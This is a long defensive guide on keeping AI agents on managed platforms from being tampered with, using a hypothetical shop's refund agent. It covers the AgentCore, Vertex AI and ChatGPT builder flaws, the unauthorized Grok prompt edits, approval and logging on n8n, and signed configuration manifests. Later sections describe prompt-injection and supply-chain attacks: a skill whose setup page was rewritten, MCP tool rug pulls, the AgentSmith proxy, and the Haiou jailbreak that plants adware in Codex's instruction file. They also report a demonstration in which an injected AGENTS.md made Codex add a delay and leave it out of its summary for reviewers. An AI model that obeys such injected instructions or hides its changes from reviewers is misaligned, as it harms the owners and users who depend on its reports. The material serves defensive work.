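An AgentCore customer can see and control more than a Dialogflow customer could, because the roles are in the customer's account and CloudTrail records some of what they do. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* is meant to detect when an agent's credentials are used elsewhere. Elastic advises customers who confirm an alert to cancel the role's active sessions, replace any secrets it could read and review everything it has done since the first suspicious call. The rule seems to focus on calls to services other than Bedrock, so it might miss an intruder who used stolen credentials only to edit another agent's memory.

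CloudTrail logs the creation of an AgentCore runtime by default, according to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*. Calls to an existing agent are data events, as on the older Bedrock service, and CloudTrail doesn't log those by default. Unless the shop had turned on data event logging, it would have no record of an outsider calling the refund agent.

Customers can also restrict who may call an agent. AWS gives the example of a healthcare company that allows calls only from its own private network, so even its developers' laptops can't reach the agent. A similar rule on the refund agent should have stopped someone with stolen credentials from calling it from their own computer. The rule might not have protected the agent's memory, which is a separate resource.

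### Vertex AI's default account

Unit 42's study of Vertex AI also concerns permissions that the customer didn't choose. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that gave them the credentials of the account Google attached to the agent by default. The attack therefore requires someone to deploy an agent containing the attacker's code. An outsider who can't deploy agents might persuade a developer to do it, since developers often share and reuse ready-made agents.

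The credentials gave the researchers read access to all the files in the customer's Cloud Storage. For the shop, that could include the refund policy and customer records. The storage permissions that Unit 42 lists only allow viewing files, so an attacker could use them to steal files but not to lengthen the return window in the policy. In earlier work on the same service, XM Cyber started with permission to update an agent and replaced a working tool, which came closer to redirection.

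Unit 42 found one possible way to make a lasting change to an agent. In the project that Google manages for each agent, the researchers could read a file that stored the agent's code in Python's pickle format. Python's documentation warns that loading a pickle file from an untrusted source can run hidden code. Someone who altered the file might be able to plant a backdoor in the agent, but the researchers did not test this.

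They also downloaded private software packages that Google uses to build the service, which raised the question of whether an attacker could tamper with a package that many customers share. Google told them its controls prevent the default account from altering those packages.

The agent's credentials also in principle covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. The agent would still have needed separate permission to open anyone's mail or files, and Google doesn't grant that by default.

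Google responded by documenting more clearly how Vertex AI uses its accounts and by changing the deployment process, so the researchers' original method may no longer work. It also recommends that customers replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. Agents still running under the default account may have more access than they need.

### ChatGPT's workspace agent builder

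The fourth finding concerns OpenAI's Workspace Agent Builder for ChatGPT. Fadilpašić reported in TechRadar (*Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, July 24, 2026) that an attacker could use the builder to create malicious agents. To start the attack, an employee had to open a single phishing link. Tight permissions would offer limited protection if that employee was allowed to build agents.

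TechRadar wrote that the link "could have spelled disaster", which suggests the danger had passed by then. A company that uses the builder should still ask OpenAI what it changed and when.

The attack created a new agent, whereas most of the tampering described so far changes an existing one. The shop could compare its refund agent with the approved version every morning and still miss a second agent called "Refund help". Staff might well trust that second agent because it appeared in the company's own workspace. The shop therefore also needs a list of the agents that should exist, and someone to investigate any agent that isn't on it.

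### The four findings compared

| Finding | Starting access | Reach | What the customer can see | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue Agent (Dialogflow CX) | Permission to edit playbooks on one agent | Every agent in the project that used Code Blocks | Playbook updates, if logged, but not the altered runtime | Google completed it in June 2026 |
| AgentCorruption (AgentCore) | A chat with one public agent that can make web requests or run commands | All AgentCore agents in the same account and region | The role's permissions and part of its activity | AWS tightened access to credentials in February 2026 and the default role by late September; customers should check older agents |
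| Workspace agent builder (ChatGPT) | An employee who opens a phishing link | New malicious agents | To confirm with OpenAI | Apparently fixed by July 24, 2026; to confirm with OpenAI |
| Default account (Vertex AI) | An agent that contains the attacker's code | All stored files in the project, and some of Google's private software | The default account's permissions, but not the projects that Google manages | Google changed its documentation and deployment process; customers should supply their own account |

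Google fixed Dialogflow for all customers. On AgentCore and Vertex AI, customers who do nothing may remain exposed, even though press coverage describes the problems as fixed.

In the Dialogflow and AgentCore cases, an attacker who controlled one agent could reach other agents only within the same project (Dialogflow) or the same account and region (AgentCore). If the shop gives its refund agent a separate project or AWS account, a compromised lunch-menu bot can't reach it by either route. This adds administration, but the shop needs to do it only for agents that can spend money or read customer records. It should also give each agent its own role, so that one agent's credentials don't give access to another's memory.

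### Questions for a provider

A company choosing a managed platform can ask the provider these questions. Even a vague answer is useful, because the company can then plan for the worst case.

1. Which of our agents share a runtime, and can code from one of them change it? For Dialogflow CX before the fix, the honest answer was every agent in the project that used Code Blocks.
2. What can a new agent access if we leave every setting alone? The provider should be able to supply the full list of permissions. Amazon's chief security officer said in December 2026 that the company uses a system called Greenlight to examine agents' access controls by automated reasoning, which means working out mathematically what a set of rules allows, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*. An AWS customer could ask whether Greenlight also checks the default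 roles.
3. When you tighten a default, does the change apply to agents we already run, and will you tell us the date? Zenity had to test AgentCore repeatedly to find out that the role had changed.
4. Do an agent's credentials work outside your platform? If they do, the customer needs an alert for that.
5. Do our network restrictions also cover the machines that run the agent's code? On Dialogflow they did not. On AgentCore, the security company BeyondTrust found a way out of a supposedly isolated mode for running code, Spcnet.it reports.
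6. Which changes do you log by default, does an entry contain the old and new text, and how long do you keep it? An entry that says only "playbook updated" gives an investigator a time and a name but not the change itself.
7. Can one employee create or publish an agent without a second person's approval? If so, a single phishing link may be enough.
8. How can we confirm that the program now running matches the settings on our screen? A provider might offer attestation, a signed statement of what is running, or it might have nothing to offer.
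9. After you repair a flaw on your own servers, do you search your records for earlier attacks and notify the customers affected? For a flaw like Rogue Agent, the customer has no good way to do this search itself.

The shop can check the answer to the second question itself by setting up two dummy agents in a test account, leaving the defaults in place and testing whether the first agent's role can read or change the second one's memory. Mitigant has built a similar repeatable test for AgentCore. The shop should repeat its own test after any major update, because providers can change defaults quietly, as AWS did when it narrowed one, and a later change could widen access.

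## Reviewing and logging changes

Patches and narrow permissions offer little protection against someone who is authorized to edit an agent. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, insiders twice changed the instructions of the chatbot Grok in 2025 without the company's approval. Like the shop's refund agent, Grok follows a system prompt that its owner stores and can change at any time, although it doesn't run on a workflow builder.

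### Two unapproved changes to Grok

In February 2025, somebody at xAI told Grok to ignore any source that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The line was in Grok's instructions for searching the web, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). A post on X that showed Grok's prompt went viral, and xAI removed the line after users reported it.

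In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. According to Babuschkin's account in eWeek, the employee had seen negative posts on X, thought the line would help, and didn't ask anyone to confirm it. Code reviewers missed the line. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved.

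The second change came on May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answer to unrelated questions. X users again noticed first. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported two days later that xAI had investigated and reversed the change.

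The change may also have affected Grok's answers on other topics. When a user later asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok expressed doubt about the accepted figure of 6 million. xAI blamed the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompts. It did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what xAI promised to do:

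- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change
- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review
- set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

Outsiders can check the first promise by looking at GitHub, although a published prompt doesn't prove that Grok is running the same text. They can't test the second, because xAI didn't specify the checks. Both explanations come from xAI alone. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that since soon after Grok's launch, people had asked whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with the chatbot's answers for political reasons.

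The two failures need different remedies. In February, reviewers missed the new line, so they needed a clearer view of what had changed. In May, somebody bypassed the review, which the system should have prevented by refusing to publish an unapproved prompt.

Unlike xAI, the shop can't count on the public to notice. Anyone can read Grok's replies on X, but each customer of the refund agent sees only their own conversation, and a customer who receives too large a refund is unlikely to report it.

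### From a draft to the live agent

For the refund agent, an approved change would go through these steps:

1. A developer edits a separate copy of the agent, which is connected to a dummy payment service.
2. The platform saves the edited copy as a fixed version.
3. A second person compares that version with the live one, line by line, and approves or rejects it.
4. The release account puts the approved version live. Nobody can edit the live agent directly.

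The reviewer has to approve a fixed version because a draft can change after approval. If the reviewer approves a draft at 16:00 and the release account publishes it at 17:00, the developer has an hour to add a sentence that nobody else has read.

Bedrock makes this mistake easy. A customer creates a fixed version of an agent by creating or updating an alias, according to AWS's *View information about versions of agents in Amazon Bedrock*. If the shop updates its live alias to do this, Bedrock can take the snapshot and release it in a single step, so the reviewer has only the draft to read before release.

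The shop can avoid this with a second alias called "candidate". Creating this alias produces a fixed version. The reviewer reads that version, and the release account then points the live alias to it. The shop still needs to record somewhere else who approved the version.

### n8n's reviews and their gaps

n8n supports more of the process, though mostly on its dearer plans. A company can link a test server and a production server to Git, the standard software for tracking changes to text files. A developer sends a workflow from the test server to Git and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague can read and approve. An administrator then pulls the approved workflow into production. n8n's *Environments (Classic)* limits this to the Business and Enterprise plans.

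If the shop turns on the "Protected instance" setting, users cannot edit source-controlled resources on the production server. Otherwise, a developer could bypass Git and edit the live workflow there.

In November 2026, n8n released a newer version of this feature for Enterprise customers. It lets a team select individual workflows and see each change marked on the workflow diagram. n8n still labels it a preview in its *Changelog* and advises customers to test it outside production. Only owners and administrators can send, apply and review changes, so the shop should check whether one administrator can do all three.

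n8n also has reviews within the product. A user submits a version, and n8n blocks publishing of that workflow while the review is open. Since October, a reviewer has been able to see several workflows in one review, each with the exact version submitted and its changes, according to n8n's *Release notes*. However, n8n describes submitting a version as something a user "can" do instead of publishing immediately. Unless the shop also restricts who may publish, a developer in a hurry may be able to skip the review.

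According to n8n's *Work with environments*, n8n does not sync credentials or the values of variables, which are named settings that several workflows can share, through Git. This is sensible, because a test server should not hold production passwords. But if the shop stores its $200 ceiling as a variable, reviewers could approve every workflow without seeing a change to the ceiling.

The agents that n8n introduced in September 2026 have drafts and published versions, as workflows do. In the publishing steps in n8n's *Build and manage agents*, a user checks for errors and selects "Publish", with no step for a second person. n8n says more governance features for agents are coming to the Enterprise plan. Until then, the shop could put the refund agent in a workflow, where developers can use Git and reviews, or limit publishing to one developer who never publishes their own edits.

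An Enterprise customer can also restrict which nodes people use. n8n checks these rules when someone saves, publishes or runs a workflow, and when an agent uses a tool. If the refund agent never needs to send data to arbitrary websites, the shop can block the node that does so. The rule would still apply if a reviewer missed the node in a long list of changes, as xAI's reviewers missed the February line.

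### Approval on other platforms

Glean, a workplace search product that also lets employees build agents, has a stricter process. A company can require a moderator's approval for publishing, in which case the old version stays live until the moderator publishes the new one. But Glean's version history covers only an agent's workflow, not its permissions, sharing settings or publishing options. If an employee shared an internal payroll agent with the whole company, the version history would not show the change.

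On Torq, an automation platform for security teams, users with the "creator" role can edit workflows but not publish them, while those with the "contributor" role can review and publish them. According to Torq's *Implement a workflow approval flow*, contributors can also submit their own workflows for review. A company that makes every developer a contributor may therefore get little protection from the approval process.

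Workato, which sells software for linking business applications, has built a review step with an audit trail. The review step is in private beta, according to Workato's *Review and approve deployments*, so only customers whom Workato accepts can use it.

### What a log entry should contain

Even a good review process needs a log, because an intruder or an impatient employee may bypass the review. A useful entry records who made the change, when they made it, what they changed, and the old and new values. Without those values, which Google's Dialogflow logs leave out, an investigator can't tell a corrected spelling mistake from a removed proof-of-purchase check.

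n8n records some settings this way. When an administrator changes a limit on how often other software may call n8n, the entry contains both values. n8n's *Stream logs to external systems* gives the example of a limit that falls from 1,200 to 100. n8n doesn't send this event if the change comes from an environment variable, meaning a setting that the server reads when it starts. The log therefore covers changes that administrators make through n8n, but not the same change made on the server underneath.

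n8n's list of events includes updates to workflows, variables and credentials, but none for editing or publishing an agent. The list may be incomplete, because n8n's changelog mentions an entry for blocked nodes that isn't on it either. The shop can find out by changing one word in a test agent's instructions, publishing it and looking for an entry.

The name in a log entry can also be misleading. If a workflow that merges approved code uses an engineer's personal GitHub login, the log shows the workflow's actions as if the engineer had done them by hand. Since June 2026, n8n workflows have been able to use a separate GitHub identity instead. For the same reason, the shop's release account should not share a login with any developer.

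An agent's activity log may also contain less than the owner expects. On Activepieces, another automation platform, audit events record that an agent took an action but not the values it passed. An investigator could see that the refund agent had made a payment, but would need the payment service's records to learn that it was for $2,000. Activepieces also doesn't record calls to tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

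### Keeping the log out of an intruder's reach

An intruder who controls the platform can usually alter the logs stored on it. On VulnCheck's decoy Langflow server, the cryptocurrency miner switched off the audit log. A company therefore needs to copy each entry promptly to a store that the platform can add to but can't change or erase. On AWS, this could be a separate account that none of the agent's developers can access.

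n8n can send its events to an outside log server or web address, but only on the Enterprise plan. It first writes each event to a file on its own server, and an intruder could change that file. Copies that have already left the server are safe if the receiving system doesn't accept deletions from n8n.

An intruder might also stop new entries from leaving. n8n's list has no event for a change to the log's destination, and since July 2026 customers have been able to change that setting through n8n's programming interface as well as on screen. Alteryx, which makes data-analysis software, records such changes with the old and new storage locations, according to its *Audit events*. An investigator could use that entry to see where the logs had gone.

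On a self-hosted n8n server, the owner can set the destination in the server's environment variables. n8n then locks the setting on screen and reapplies it at every start. This stops someone who has only stolen an administrator's n8n password from changing the destination, but not someone who controls the server.

Log entries can also stop arriving for innocent reasons. By default, n8n temporarily stops sending to a destination after five failures within a minute. The shop can run a trivial workflow every ten minutes and have the receiving system raise an alert if its entry doesn't arrive. Somebody should investigate every alert, because a network fault and an intruder's interference look the same at first.

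Approvals need the same protection. n8n can collect an approval through Slack, a workplace chat service, and record who gave it and when, but an intruder who controlled n8n could forge the approval as well as make the change. The shop should keep its approvals in a separate system, such as its ticketing software.

### Events that deserve an alert

The shop can set an alert for every change without a matching approval, rather than for every edit. Each approval would contain the identifier of the version it covers. When a version goes live, a small program outside the platform looks for its identifier among the approvals and alerts someone if it isn't there. In a normal week, when the shop publishes two approved changes, this produces no alerts.

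Some events are rare and serious enough to deserve an alert even when the person responsible had permission:

- somebody turns off logging or the review requirement, or changes where the log goes
- somebody changes a spending limit or a credential of the refund agent
- somebody installs a community node on the server
- somebody opens the server to outside AI assistants, which can then build and change agents on n8n
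- somebody stops requiring a second login step, such as a code from a phone.

The alert should go to at least two people, because the account that made the change may belong to the person on duty. An unusual hour is a weaker signal because people also work late and in other time zones, although xAI's May change did come at 3:15 in the morning in California.

Whoever receives the alert needs a quick way to stop the agent. Amazon Bedrock customers can pause a deployed agent without editing permission policies. On n8n, a user can unpublish the agent, which takes it offline but keeps its draft.

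### A refund limit that changes at 02:10

Suppose the shop now has n8n's Enterprise plan and a protected production server. The shop keeps the $200 ceiling as a variable so that the managers can adjust it before holidays. On a Wednesday at 02:10, someone logged in as one of the developers raises it to $2,000. The shop's ticketing system contains no approval for the change.

| Record | What it shows | Would it expose the change? |
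|---|---|---|
| Audit log in a separate store | An updated variable at 02:10, under the developer's name | Yes, if somebody compares it with the approvals |
| Ticketing system | No approval that night | Only in combination with the audit log |
| Payment service | Refunds above $200 | Yes, but only after the agent has paid one |
| Git history | No change, because n8n leaves variable values out | No |
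| Workflow's version history | No new version, because the workflow contains only the variable's name | No |
| Log of workflow runs | Ordinary, successful runs | No |

A careful team that relied on Git would have missed this change. The audit log records it, but the entry may not include the old and new limits, because n8n's documentation lists old and new values for changes to rate limits but not for changes to variables. The investigator can read the new limit on the settings screen and find the old one in the last approval.

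With an automatic alert, somebody could restore the limit by 02:20. If the shop compares its logs and approvals at 09:00 each morning, the wrong limit stays in place for 6 hours and 50 minutes. At 400 requests a day, spread evenly, the agent would decide roughly 114 of them in that time. The wrong limit raises the most it could pay out on them from $22,800 to $228,000. Few customers would ask for $2,000, but an intruder who had raised the limit would presumably submit some large claims.

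The entry doesn't prove that the developer made the change. The developer might have been fixing an urgent problem and forgotten to ask, or an intruder might have stolen the password. The shop should phone the developer rather than send a message, because an intruder may also be able to read the developer's messages.

Raising the limit another way would leave different traces. If the limit were a rule written into the workflow, raising it would create a new version of the workflow that a reviewer could compare with the old one. If an intruder wrote the new limit directly to n8n's database, as CodeWall says an outsider could have done with Lilli's prompts, n8n would probably not create an audit entry. The shop might then learn of the change only from the payment service.

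### What review costs

People choose low-code tools because they can build something and use it the same day, and review slows this down. *How do you review n8n Enterprise workflows without a full staging environment?*, a post on n8n's community forum, describes a company where about 90 people build workflows every day. The company wants a colleague to review every change before it runs in production, because some workflows now affect critical systems. But it can't build a realistic test environment, since many of the outside services it uses don't offer test accounts.

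If each of the 90 people at that company made two changes a week and each review took ten minutes, reviewing every change would take 30 hours a week, most of one person's job. Reviewers would probably also start approving changes without reading them. Delays can also weaken security, because employees who have to wait two days for a spelling correction may build their next agent on a server that nobody else knows about.

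The company could instead require review only for agents that can spend money, read customer records or change other systems. The shop's refund agent qualifies, and reviewing its two changes a week would take about 20 minutes. The lunch-menu bot wouldn't need review, as long as it has its own credentials and can't reach the refund agent.

Even without a test account, a colleague can compare two versions of an agent. That is enough to catch a raised limit or a new email recipient, but not a subtle fault that appears only when the agent runs. To look for such faults, the developer can run the agent with a dummy in place of the one dangerous tool and leave the other tools connected, as long as they only read data.

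In an emergency, the developer on call should be able to restore the agent's last approved version at any hour without waiting for a reviewer, because a second person has already read that text. If the fix needs new text, the shop can pause the agent and have staff handle refunds until a reviewer is available. At 400 requests a day, staff would have to decide about 17 refunds for each hour the agent is paused.

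A small company may spend more on the plans than on the reviewers' time. Without n8n's Business or Enterprise plan, the shop gets neither the link to Git nor the streamed audit log. It can still limit publishing to one person, have a second person read an exported copy of each change, and ask the payment service to alert it to any refund above $200. The payment alert is the most valuable because it works no matter how the limit was changed.

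## Verifying that the running configuration is the approved one

A log contains only the changes that some program recorded, and a direct edit to n8n's database may well leave no entry. The shop therefore also needs to compare the configuration itself with a baseline, a trusted record of what the shop approved. This works no matter how someone made the change or whose login they used.

A person could compare one short prompt by eye, but hardly anyone would check a whole agent that way every hour. A program can do this by comparing digests, which are short values that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. The most common function, SHA-256, turns a single sentence or a 300-page manual into 64 characters. If one letter of the input changes, the digest changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

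### Building the manifest

1. Collect every part of the configuration that the inventory lists, from the place where the runtime reads it.
2. Put each part in one standard form. A platform may export the same settings twice with the fields in a different order, which would change the digest for no good reason. Most platforms export settings as JSON, a text format, and a published specification, RFC 8785, fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the way to write numbers.
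3. Compute a separate digest for each part, so that a mismatch shows which part changed.
4. List the names and digests in a manifest, together with the agent's name and a version number.
5. After a second person has approved the content, sign the manifest. A signature uses a pair of keys. The private key makes the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The private key has to stay somewhere the platform can't reach.
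6. Compare. A separate program, the checker, collects the parts again through a read-only login, repeats steps 2 and 3, and compares the results with the manifest. It does this before each release goes live and at intervals afterwards.

The fifth step matters because an intruder who can edit both the configuration and an unsigned manifest could make them match. Signing doesn't prevent this if the platform holds the private key, because the intruder could then sign the new manifest too.

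The standard form of the configuration should keep the text of prompts and documents exactly as it is, and omit only fields that can't affect the agent, such as the time somebody last opened the page. If it removed invisible characters from the system prompt, an intruder could write instructions in those characters without changing the digest.

For each password, the manifest should give the name and version of its entry in the vault instead of a digest. If the manifest contained a digest, anyone who got hold of it could find a short password by computing the digest of each guess until one matched.

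### The check as a formula

The configuration passes if

V(K, M, S) = true, and A = B, and H(N(xᵢ)) = dᵢ for every part i in A.

- M is the approved manifest, S is its signature and K is the public key of whoever signs the shop's releases. V tests the signature, and gives "true" only if the matching private key signed exactly this manifest.
- A is the set of parts that M lists, and B is the set of parts that the checker finds now.
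- xᵢ is the present content of part i. N puts it in the standard form, and H is the hash function.
- dᵢ is the digest that M gives for part i.

It is easy to forget to check that the approved and running sets of tools are identical (A = B). If an intruder attaches a fifth tool to the refund agent, the four approved tools still match their digests, and only comparing the two sets reveals the extra one.

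M must also be the current manifest. An old manifest's signature stays valid, so if the shop's limit was once $500, an intruder could restore that configuration along with its matching manifest. The checker should get the current version number from outside the platform, for example from the ticketing system where the shop keeps its approvals.

### The refund agent's manifest

In the Bedrock version of the refund agent, the $200 ceiling is a setting on the Lambda function that pays refunds. In this example, an intruder has raised it to $2,000. The table shows some of the manifest's entries, with invented digests cut to four characters.

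| Part | Present content | Approved digest | Present digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Model name and server address | Unchanged | b904 | b904 |
| List of tools | The same four tools | 52da | 52da |
| Refund tool's code | Unchanged | e83f | e83f |
| Refund tool's settings | Ceiling of 2,000 instead of 200 | 19a6 | c07b |
| Content filters | Unchanged | 4d70 | 4d70 |
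| Refund policy | Unchanged | a2f8 | a2f8 |

A digest of the prompt alone would have missed this change because the prompt is identical. A digest of the tool's code, which Lambda reports for every function, would also have missed it because a function's settings are not part of its code package. The full manifest reveals the change and shows which row changed.

If the intruder had instead replaced the refund policy with one that allows returns for 365 days, only the last row would differ. If the shop hadn't listed the policy, its hourly check would find no differences while the agent refunded year-old purchases. Checking the policy file may not be enough either, because the agent searches an index built from it. Where the platform allows, the shop should also compare the passages in the index with the approved text.

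How often to run the check depends on how much damage the shop can accept. At 400 requests a day, an hourly check lets through about 17 requests before it finds the new ceiling, worth at most $34,000. A check every five minutes lets through one or two. But hourly checks at 02:00 and 03:00 would miss an intruder who raises the ceiling at 02:05 and restores it at 02:55. The shop can prevent this by checking the refund tool's settings before each payment.

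The cryptography adds almost nothing to the time a payment takes. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a paper on securing agents, measured about 102 microseconds to make a signature and 89 to verify one on an ordinary eight-core machine. It gives the network delay of a call to a model as 50 to 500 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer. Collecting the parts through the platform's interface will usually take longer than checking them. The larger burden is on staff, who have to sign a new manifest for every approved release. A team that forgets will get false alarms until it starts to ignore them.

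### The tool that changed after approval

A manifest protects the shop only if its digests cover what the agent will actually read. The security company AIR tested what happens otherwise with a skill called brand-landingpage, which claimed to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), the experiment went like this:

1. AIR got the skill accepted into a marketplace whose code repository had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and advertised it on Instagram.
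2. The skill contained no setup instructions of its own. It told the agent to follow the documentation on a website, which AIR controlled and which at first led to Google's real documentation.
3. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR rewrote the page. Agents that followed it now downloaded and ran a script, which did nothing but send the user's email address to AIR.

AIR, which was about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed these figures. The weakness is well established, because the scanners AIR tried examined only the skill's own files. One scanner's April 23 audit described the look-alike website as "the vendor's domain" (Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026)). A second audit on May 2 also rated the skill safe.

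A manifest of the skill's files would have failed in the same way. AIR rewrote the page but did not change the skill, so the skill's digest would have matched before and after.

The remedy is content pinning, which means approving exact content by its digest instead of by a name, version number or link. The shop would save a copy of the setup page, list that copy in the manifest and have the agent read it. It should also stop the agent from fetching instructions from anywhere else. The drawback is that useful updates, including security fixes, don't arrive until somebody has read and approved them.

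### Pinning a tool's definition

Tools that agents reach through MCP have a similar problem. Before an agent uses such a tool, it receives a definition containing the tool's name, description, and input and output formats. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) points out that standard MCP gives no way to verify where a definition came from. Once a user has approved a tool, the software typically doesn't check the definition again as long as the name stays the same. A provider can therefore win approval for a harmless tool and change it later, which *ETDI* calls a "rug pull".

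The proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface has the provider sign each tool definition along with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The user's software stores a digest of what the user approved. If a new definition arrives under the old version number with a different digest, the software treats this as tampering and asks for approval again.

Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts to upload financial documents but keeps its name and version. Their check would catch this if the provider also changed the tool's definition. If only the code on the provider's server changed, the digest would still match, and the user would have to rely on limits on what the tool can access. They suggest adding a digest of the tool's programming interface, but a tool can also misbehave without changing its interface. They have published code to show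 that the design is feasible, but no measurements of its speed or of how many attacks it stops.

The shop can verify its own four tools more thoroughly, because it can compute a digest of their code. A courier's tracking tool runs on the courier's server, so the shop can pin only the tool's definition.

### AgentSmith and borrowed agents

LangSmith is a platform from the company LangChain for testing and monitoring applications built on language models. It includes a public library where people share prompts and agents. The security company Noma found that a shared agent could carry a hidden setting that sent all its traffic through somebody else's server, and named the flaw AgentSmith. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this server could collect the user's OpenAI key, prompts and documents. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* adds that the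 server could manipulate the model's replies.

A company that copied the agent for its own use also copied the setting. Its developers might have read the prompt carefully, found nothing wrong and approved the agent. The refund agent's manifest lists the model server's address next to the model's name because an entry with only the name would still match if every customer's conversation were passing through a stranger's computer.

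Noma reported the flaw on October 29, 2024, and LangChain fixed it eight days later. LangSmith now warns users who copy an agent that has a custom server setting. The flaw scored 8.8 for severity but has no CVE number, according to BeyondMachines. Press coverage describes what an attacker could have done but mentions no victims.

A related flaw that did get a CVE number affected LangSmith's software library, which lets developers fetch a prompt by its owner's name and its title. OSV's *CVE-2026-45134* explains that a fetched prompt can include model settings that affect how the application runs, and that older versions of the library treated a stranger's public prompt the same as one from the developer's own organisation. LangChain fixed this in version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript. A company can avoid the problem by reviewing a public prompt once and keeping its own copy.

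### Haiou

The AIR and Noma cases were demonstrations by researchers, but Haiou is a package that somebody actually distributed. It is a jailbreak for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a set of instructions meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. The package also edits the global instruction file that Codex trusts, so that when a user types a greeting such as "hello", Codex replies with an advertisement for a paid service that gives access to AI models. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (November 3, 2026) introduced a name for this second function.

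The jailbreak toolkit's GitHub page had 403 stars and 77 copies by early November, after less than four months, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026). These numbers indicate interest but don't measure how many people installed it. Some users may have got it without looking for it, because Codex-X, a graphical tool for configuring Codex, also included the jailbreak.

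Drimel (2026) writes in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that Check Point did not see Haiou steal any company data and has no evidence that the advertised service is malicious. Anyone who installs a jailbreak also wants the agent's behaviour to change, though presumably not in this way. So Haiou is a mild case of redirection, and it came through a package rather than a captured platform. But the same method could make an agent recommend a particular supplier, which users would be much less likely to notice than an advertisement after "hello".

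Drimel also reports that in Check Point's tests, Anthropic's Claude Code recognised the injected instruction and declined to follow it. A model can sometimes resist a bad instruction even in a file it normally follows, but an owner can't count on this.

A manifest that listed the instruction file would have exposed the edit at the next check. But if a company had installed Haiou first and then made its baseline from whatever was running, the approved configuration would include the advertisement. The first manifest should therefore come from text that somebody has read.

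Trusted instruction files can also change without anyone installing a new agent package. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration in which a compromised software library rewrote Codex's instruction file. The agent then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left this out of its summary for reviewers. A check at deployment would have come too early to catch the rewritten file, so a coding agent's instruction file needs checking whenever the agent starts work and after it installs any package.

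### What signatures and other records prove

Vendors offer several kinds of evidence about software and agents, and they prove different things.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it could miss in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a manifest | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this list | A new refund policy, if the list leaves the policy out |
| Provenance record | Which source code and build system produced a program | A higher ceiling in settings that the program reads later |
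| AI bill of materials | What its author declared as the system's components | A tool that somebody added afterwards |
| Signed agent card | Who published this description of the agent | An edited system prompt |
| Hardware attestation | Which measured program is running in a protected area of a genuine chip | A harmful prompt in a database that nobody measured |

Sigstore is a free service for signing software. A developer logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived private key to steal. Sigstore records each signature in a public log. Someone who stole the developer's login could still sign a harmful program, but the developer could find that signature in the log.

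*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) puts the time to check these signatures at roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds per npm package, depending on the connection to the log. Checking a server's 1,000 packages one after another would take about two to eight minutes, which is fast enough for a nightly check but too slow to run before every reply. The paper's own system avoids contacting a public log and takes 1 to 2 milliseconds per package.

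The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, applies the same idea to models. Its model-signing tool lists a digest of every file in a model and signs the list, either through Sigstore or with the owner's own key. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can use this, but the refund agent calls its model over the internet, so the shop has no model files to check. The shop can request a dated version of the model, but it has to trust the provider to serve it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, a method that aims to prove which model produced a given output.

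A provenance record is a signed statement of how a program was built. If an intruder replaces the order-lookup program with one built on their own laptop, the record will be missing or wrong. But if the intruder adds a harmful line to the shop's source code, the official build system will produce a harmful program with a valid record.

### Bills of materials and agent cards

A bill of materials lists a product's components. According to *AgentFlow* (2026), the list for ordinary software covers packages and their known flaws, and the list for AI adds models and datasets. The paper argues that a list for agents should also show which tools each agent can call and which data each tool can reach. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) similarly finds that existing lists leave out what an agent is allowed to do. For the refund agent, that would be permission to pay out up to $200 at a time, which matters more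 to the shop than the version of the agent's email library.

There is no agreed format yet for listing an agent's components. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that includes system prompts, the agent's initial memory and its MCP servers, which it says is neither a ratified standard nor a working tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) goes further, but only for skills. It generates a list of an agent's skills, with each one's digest and declared permissions, in CycloneDX, a format that companies' existing security software can read. Without digests, a bill of materials can help the shop draw up its inventory, but the checker has no digests to compare.

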